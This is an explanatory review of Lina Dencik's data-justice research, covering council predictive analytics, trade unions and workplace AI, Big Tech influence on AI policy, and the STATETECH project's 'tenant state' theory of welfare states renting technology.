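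So the researchers compiled one themselves. They sent 423 freedom of information requests to local authorities and their partners, and received 328 responses (Dencik, Redden and colleagues, *The 'golden view'*, 2019). They identified 53 councils that used predictive analytics. They also interviewed 17 public sector workers and 10 people from civil society groups, and studied six systems in detail.

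The figure of 53 is approximate, because councils had no shared idea of what counted as data analytics. The list includes general-purpose software such as Tableau, which makes charts, as well as systems that profile families. Nineteen of the councils used Risk Based Verification, which gives each benefit claim a risk rating that determines how thoroughly staff should check it. No other kind of system appears nearly as often, so people claiming benefits were among those most likely to be scored.

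The six systems had little in common. Bristol combined 35 sets of data on social issues and gave every child in the city a score for their risk of exploitation. Kent used health and care records without names to plan services for the whole population. Manchester asked people for consent, but Hackney did not, because the council thought asking for consent would make its system for identifying families in need less effective.

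The main finding was that none of the six gave people a way to see their score, find out how the system produced it, or challenge it. The person a record describes is the one best able to notice an error in it, but may never know the record exists.

Officials had serious reasons for wanting these systems. Some children had died after agencies failed to share what they knew, and central government had cut councils' funding by up to 60% since 2010. Staff also stressed that professionals still made the decisions. But Dencik and colleagues found that interviewees often could not say what effect the systems had had, so the benefits were unproven. Most of the harms were also unproven, since campaigners worried about stigma and about systems that treat signs of poverty as signs of risk, but the researchers did not measure how often either happened.

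### Giving citizens a say

The Open Society Foundations also paid for the follow-up, Towards Democratic Auditing, which studied how citizens could influence these systems. According to the Data Justice Lab's *Towards Democratic Auditing*, the project started on 1 December 2018 and was due to last two years, with strands on citizens, public organisations, civil society and data literacy. The final report, *Civic Participation in the Datafied Society* (Hintz, Dencik and colleagues, 2022), came out in July 2022. It examined facial recognition and Risk Based Verification, and surveyed models of civic engagement. It also found that campaigners and research institutes saw procurement, the process by which public bodies buy things, as a key point at which to make data systems more accountable. This finding carried over into Dencik's next project.

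That next project was about the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, which requires public bodies to set objectives for social, cultural, environmental and economic well-being, consider long-term needs and involve citizens. Dencik wanted to know whether the Act could also advance data justice. She was the only lead researcher, and the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales was a partner. The research took place in 2021, with a workshop for policymakers in October. Dencik's closing form for the funder, *Advancing Data Justice in the Future Generations (Wales) Act*, lists 27 interviews, while the full report gives 26.

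The full report, Brand and Dencik's *Advancing data justice in the Wellbeing of Future Generations (Wales) Act* (2023), found a gap between the Act's aims and how public bodies bought technology. Interviewees said the Act had encouraged them to look for wider benefits, such as jobs for disadvantaged people, when making other purchases, but they talked mostly about skills and efficiency when discussing digital ones. Officials asked people how to improve a website, but rarely whether a public body should use a data system at all.

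Brand and Dencik suggested that public bodies could write enforceable conditions into contracts with technology suppliers. Officials in Amsterdam and Helsinki had already drafted clauses on data quality, access to data, transparency and auditing. The proposal is more concrete than most in Dencik's work, though a small council may lack the expertise or bargaining power to insist on such terms. Brand and Dencik accepted that the public sector would need more power in its dealings with industry.

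The interviewees were mostly officials and people from established organisations, so the report is a better guide to how institutions understood the Act than to what residents wanted from it. Some officials valued consultation mainly as a way to get the public to accept data projects, and a few were nervous that it might worry people unnecessarily.

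## What has Dencik done since moving to Goldsmiths?

Dencik probably moved from Cardiff to Goldsmiths between July 2023 and May 2024. Cardiff University still named her as a contact for the Data Justice Lab on 11 July 2023, but she may already have left by then, because she has remained a director of the Lab since leaving. She had previously taught and written her doctorate at Goldsmiths, and in 2020 she published *The Media Manifesto* with Natalie Fenton and Des Freedman, both professors there, and Justin Schlosberg.

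Dencik is Professor and University Research Leader in AI Justice in the Department of Media, Communications and Cultural Studies. She still used this title on 5 June 2026 in *Postdoc positions on ERC-funded STATETECH project* (Dencik, 2026), a message to a mailing list for internet researchers.

At Goldsmiths, Dencik is building a research programme in AI Justice. According to her staff page, it covers the state, work and everyday life, policy and regulation, and the possibility of fairer and more sustainable computing infrastructure. The Goldsmiths job advert *Research Assistant in AI Justice* gives the programme's central question as what social justice looks like in an age of AI. The Data Justice Lab started with a very similar question in 2017, and Dencik treats AI as a recent form of the data systems she already studied.

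The interest in infrastructure is newer. Gavin Duffy, a sociologist who works with Dencik, studies how talk about AI and the physical infrastructure behind it both make AI products seem inevitable. Goldsmiths' *Dr Gavin Duffy* lists a forthcoming paper on what "AI justice" means, which may soon give the programme a fuller definition of its name. The programme also runs public events, such as a February 2026 lecture on responsible AI by Sanjay Sharma of the University of Warwick.

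### Unions and AI at work

Dencik was researching labour long before the move. After the 2015 book on worker resistance, she wrote a working paper with Sánchez-Monedero on data in the workplace (2019). Her 2021 chapter *Towards data justice unionism?* looked at AI governance from a labour perspective. The title suggests a union movement that treats data systems as a social justice issue, which fits what she and her colleagues hoped for in 2016. Goldsmiths also lists a 2023 paper with Jessica Brand and Sarah Murphy, *The Datafied Workplace and Trade Unions in the UK*.

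The main piece of this work since then is a report for TUC Cymru, the Welsh branch of Britain's trade union federation. According to TUC Cymru's *AI Equalities at Work*, the federation wanted to know how the risks of AI differ for women, disabled workers, ethnic minorities, older and younger workers, and people who speak minority languages such as Welsh.

For *AI Inequalities at Work*, Dencik, Brand and colleagues (2025) reviewed existing research from around the world and collected no new data. For most of the groups, they looked at hiring, "algorithmic management" (software that directs, evaluates or disciplines workers) and generative AI, and then at what people had done in response. The chapter on languages is arranged differently and is mostly about whether AI helps or hinders the use of minority languages.

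They found that AI tends to extend existing inequalities. Workers can lose out because employers use AI on them more, because the systems treat them worse, or because they lack the resources to benefit from AI. Young people are more exposed to AI because large organisations use automated hiring most for entry-level jobs, and because young workers are overrepresented in platform work, where software often manages them. The systems are more likely to exclude older workers.

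The review also includes some positive examples. People have built language models for minority languages, and some AI tools help disabled workers do jobs that previously excluded them. But in *AI Inequalities*, an article for the TUC's website, Dencik warned that disabled workers could lose badly as the economy comes to rely on AI.

Some of the evidence on age is not really about AI:

- In a Swedish experiment, researchers made up 6,000 CVs and gave them random ages between 35 and 70. Callbacks fell with age in every occupation, and fell faster for women.
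- In a 2017 lawsuit in California, older people alleged that companies including T-Mobile and Amazon had aimed job adverts on Facebook at younger users.
- An American in his forties could not finish an online application because the menu of graduation years began in 1995.

These are good examples of discrimination. But the Swedish study measured how employers respond to age, the companies in the lawsuit had allegedly chosen whom to target, and the menu was just badly designed. The examples support the view of Dencik and colleagues that the setting matters at least as much as the technology, but they also make it hard to tell how much AI adds to existing unfairness.

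Another finding may already be out of date. The review suggests that highly educated workers aged 25 to 54, including programmers, will see large changes from AI but can probably adapt. This is based partly on an American study from 2019, when generative AI could not yet write much useful code.

Dencik and colleagues also criticized how European governments approach discrimination by AI. Policy has focused on "algorithmic bias", meaning skewed data or models, and on remedies such as audits and impact assessments. Removing a sensitive category such as ethnicity from the data may not help, because a model can still discriminate if it uses other information that stands in for it. Their larger objection is that a technical fix leaves the workplace as it was, so a system that speeds up work would still do so after its bias was removed.

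They therefore called for stricter government regulation to prevent the harm before it occurs, including ways to refuse AI. They also wanted workers, especially those AI is most likely to harm, to have more power over workplace decisions. This would require employers to share control over whether to introduce a system as well as explain how it works. They urged unions and other worker representatives to make the same case as the Welsh and UK authorities plan for an AI-driven economy, and to build on an AI bill the TUC had already drafted.

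The right to refuse needs the most work. A job applicant who refuses automated screening may lose the chance of the job, so refusal would probably have to be collective. Collective refusal fits the argument of *'Rescuing' data justice?*, but the young and insecure workers in the report are among the least likely to have a union to refuse for them.

### Who influences AI policy?

AIDEMOCRACY, short for "Democracy, AI and Big Tech", examines how large technology companies influence AI policy in the UK, the US and Canada. Dencik leads it, with Victor Pickard of the University of Pennsylvania and her Data Justice Lab colleague Joanna Redden, of Western University in Canada.

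AIDEMOCRACY's funding comes through the Trans-Atlantic Platform, a partnership of research funders. The German Research Foundation (DFG)'s *Summary of the 18 successful DGT Call Projects* lists the project's three funders as the Economic and Social Research Council in Britain, the National Endowment for the Humanities in the US, and the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council in Canada. The 18 projects in the call received about £11 million in total, according to DFG's *Democracy, Governance & Trust (T-AP DGT)*. An equal split would give each project about £600,000.

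Dencik told Goldsmiths that the project looks at four channels of influence:

- **Lobbying**, when companies try to persuade ministers and officials directly.
- **Public relations**, which can change what journalists and voters think AI is for.
- **Revolving doors**, when people move between jobs in government and jobs in the industry it regulates.
- **Government contracts**, which give a company regular contact with officials and can make them reliant on it.

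The topics have shifted somewhat. Goldsmiths' *Post-doctoral Research Associate*, an earlier advert for a two-year post, mentions studying data centres, intellectual property and automation through interviews and an analysis of how people talk about AI. By April 2026 the emphasis was on environmental sustainability. Goldsmiths' *Postdoctoral Research Associate* (2026) describes a half-time post collecting data on public procurement and investment in AI infrastructure, and mapping the networks that connect the technology industry with politics.

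Dencik was already interested in sustainability in 2023, when she joined fifteen other researchers in an article calling for a "digital green deal". The subject is also a sensible place to look for corporate influence, because a government that wants both more data centres and lower emissions has to make choices that companies care about.

AIDEMOCRACY does not appear to have published results yet. Influence will be the hardest thing for it to establish. A map of contacts can show that a former minister now works for a technology company, or that the company met officials twelve times, but not that policy would have been different without those contacts. A government that already wanted to expand AI would also meet the companies that build it.

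Better evidence would come from cases where a company asked for something specific and the government changed a draft to include it. The team would also need cases where companies lobbied and lost. Comparing the countries may help, since many of the same companies operate in all three. If they lobbied equally hard everywhere but got what they wanted in only one country, lobbying alone would not explain the result.

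### STATETECH

Dencik's largest project is STATETECH, hosted by Goldsmiths and funded by a €2.5 million ERC Advanced Grant. The ERC selected 281 projects for these grants from 2,534 proposals.

Its official start date is unclear, but most of the research is only now starting. Dencik advertised four postdoctoral posts in June 2026, each lasting three years. The first three were due to start on 1 October.

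STATETECH grew out of earlier work on Britain. Dencik's chapter *The Datafied Welfare State* (2021) looked at the welfare state and digital platforms after Covid-19 had made both more important. She quoted a 2018 warning from Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, that the British welfare state was disappearing "behind a webpage and an algorithm". The project extends this work to Europe and to the companies that supply the technology. Its examples include software that predicts benefit fraud, safeguarding apps in schools and algorithms that help with medical diagnosis.

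Dencik's main idea is the "tenant state", a state that depends on technology it rents from private companies. She took the word partly from contracts, in which technology providers often call a government their "client" or "tenant". She also drew on research about economic rent, which is income from owning something that others need to use. A company that runs a government's software on its own machines can charge for as long as the service exists, while a company that sells the government a computer is paid only once.

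She approaches the idea through four themes:

| Theme | What it concerns | Work planned in the first four posts |
|---|---|---|
| Governmentality (the ideas and methods by which a state governs people) | How platforms and AI change officials' decisions and people's experience of services | Two researchers will observe public bureaucracies in several countries |
| Infrastructure | Who controls the systems and computing power that services need | One researcher will analyse governments' platforms and AI applications |
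| Rentierism | How providers make money from governments, and on what terms | One researcher will study documents about partnerships |
| Political regulation | Whether a dependent state can still regulate and protect its citizens | None |

These themes connect when, for example, a benefits office moves its claims onto a rented platform. Staff start to organise their work around what the software can record and recommend. The software needs computing power that only a few companies can supply at that scale. After several years, the office has lost the people and records it would need to run the service any other way, so the provider can raise the price or change the terms. The government may then hesitate to regulate a company it relies on to pay benefits.

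Dencik's own example is contact tracing during the pandemic. Apple and Google control the operating systems on nearly all smartphones, and she argued that this allowed them to set the standard for contact-tracing apps across major governments. In Britain, for example, the government first tested an app that would send data about contacts to a central database, but iPhones restricted the Bluetooth signals it relied on. In June 2020 the government switched to Apple and Google's system, which matched contacts on people's own phones.

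This is strong evidence that a company can overrule an elected government on a technical question with political consequences, but weaker evidence for the rest of the theory. Apple and Google did not charge for the system, so governments depended on them but paid no rent. Many privacy experts also preferred the companies' design to a central database. Dencik could reply that a good outcome does not settle who should have made the decision, and that the companies might choose worse next time. She acknowledged that this happened in a crisis, but thought the same kind of dependence also needs attention in the ordinary work of the welfare state.

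### Is a tenant state different from privatisation?

Older criticism of the welfare state's decline focused mostly on privatisation, in which the state typically sells an asset or pays a company to run a service, and on neoliberalism, the belief that markets should do more and governments less. Dencik argues that renting technology creates different risks, which may need different responses, according to *From welfare to tenant state?*, the University of Groningen's announcement of a lecture she gave in May 2026.

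A council that outsources its rubbish collection seems to keep more control than a tenant state does. A company does the work, but the council can say what it wants, check whether the bins are empty and hire someone else. A tenant state may keep the service in public hands, with its own staff making the decisions, but it lacks control over the system they use. The same provider may also serve dozens of governments, so it can set rules for all of them at once.

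However, privatisation has made the state a tenant before. Under Britain's private finance initiative, companies built hospitals and schools, and public bodies paid them yearly charges, often for 25 years or more, under contracts that were also expensive and hard to leave. If the STATETECH team finds only high prices and long contracts, "tenant state" will just rename a known problem. The idea would be more useful if the team found effects that hospital buildings don't have, such as a software update that nobody in the health service requested changing how nurses decide whom to treat first.

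The argument would also be stronger if governments had tried to leave a provider and failed, if agencies had rewritten their rules to suit the software, or if ministers had weakened regulation because they feared losing a supplier. It would be weaker if governments regularly switched providers at a reasonable cost. The contract clauses that officials in Amsterdam and Helsinki drafted are a useful test, because a city that can insist on access to its data and the right to audit a system looks more like an ordinary customer than a tenant.

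DATAJUSTICE found that institutions use data systems in very different ways, so Denmark and Greece probably don't rely on technology companies in the same way. STATETECH is meant to study both general European tendencies and differences between types of welfare state.

The project runs some risk of merely confirming its own assumptions. According to CORDIS, it starts from the premise that the relationship between welfare states and technology providers is "qualitatively different" from earlier ways of providing services, and that the European social model, which combines markets with strong social protection, is turning into a "socio-technical" one. Critics would dispute the first of these. But the project also sets out to test theories of new forms of state and includes archival research, which could show whether governments depended on their suppliers in similar ways in the past.

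### What Dencik wants to change

Dencik said in the Goldsmiths interview that there is "no easy answer" to what a fairer computing infrastructure would require. She pointed to a range of existing proposals:

- technology that people develop for the public interest, with communities at the centre of the design
- data commons, in which a group governs shared data together
- platform cooperatives, which workers or users own
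- different supply chains and methods of production, possibly including "de-computing" or degrowth, which would mean using less computing overall.

More generally, she wants to reduce the power of the largest technology companies, including their control of infrastructure, so that such alternatives can grow. She thinks this will take substantial political mobilisation and pressure.

Her position goes further than the "digital sovereignty" that many EU politicians now support, which aims to make Europe less dependent on American companies. Renting from a French or German provider would protect a government from decisions made in Washington or California, but the government would still depend on a provider it didn't own. By contrast, Dencik noted that successive UK governments have courted American companies such as Palantir and Amazon, including for public sector work.

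Some of the proposals are hard to combine. To stop renting computing power, a government would probably have to build or buy a lot of its own, while de-computing would mean using less. It could do both by running fewer systems and owning the ones it kept, but someone would then have to decide which services can do without such systems.

If, as the theory holds, states have become so dependent on technology companies that they struggle to regulate them, they are poorly placed to carry out the remedy of breaking up those companies' power. This may be why Dencik puts her hopes in political pressure from outside government, as she did in 2015 when she wrote about cleaners and fast-food workers.
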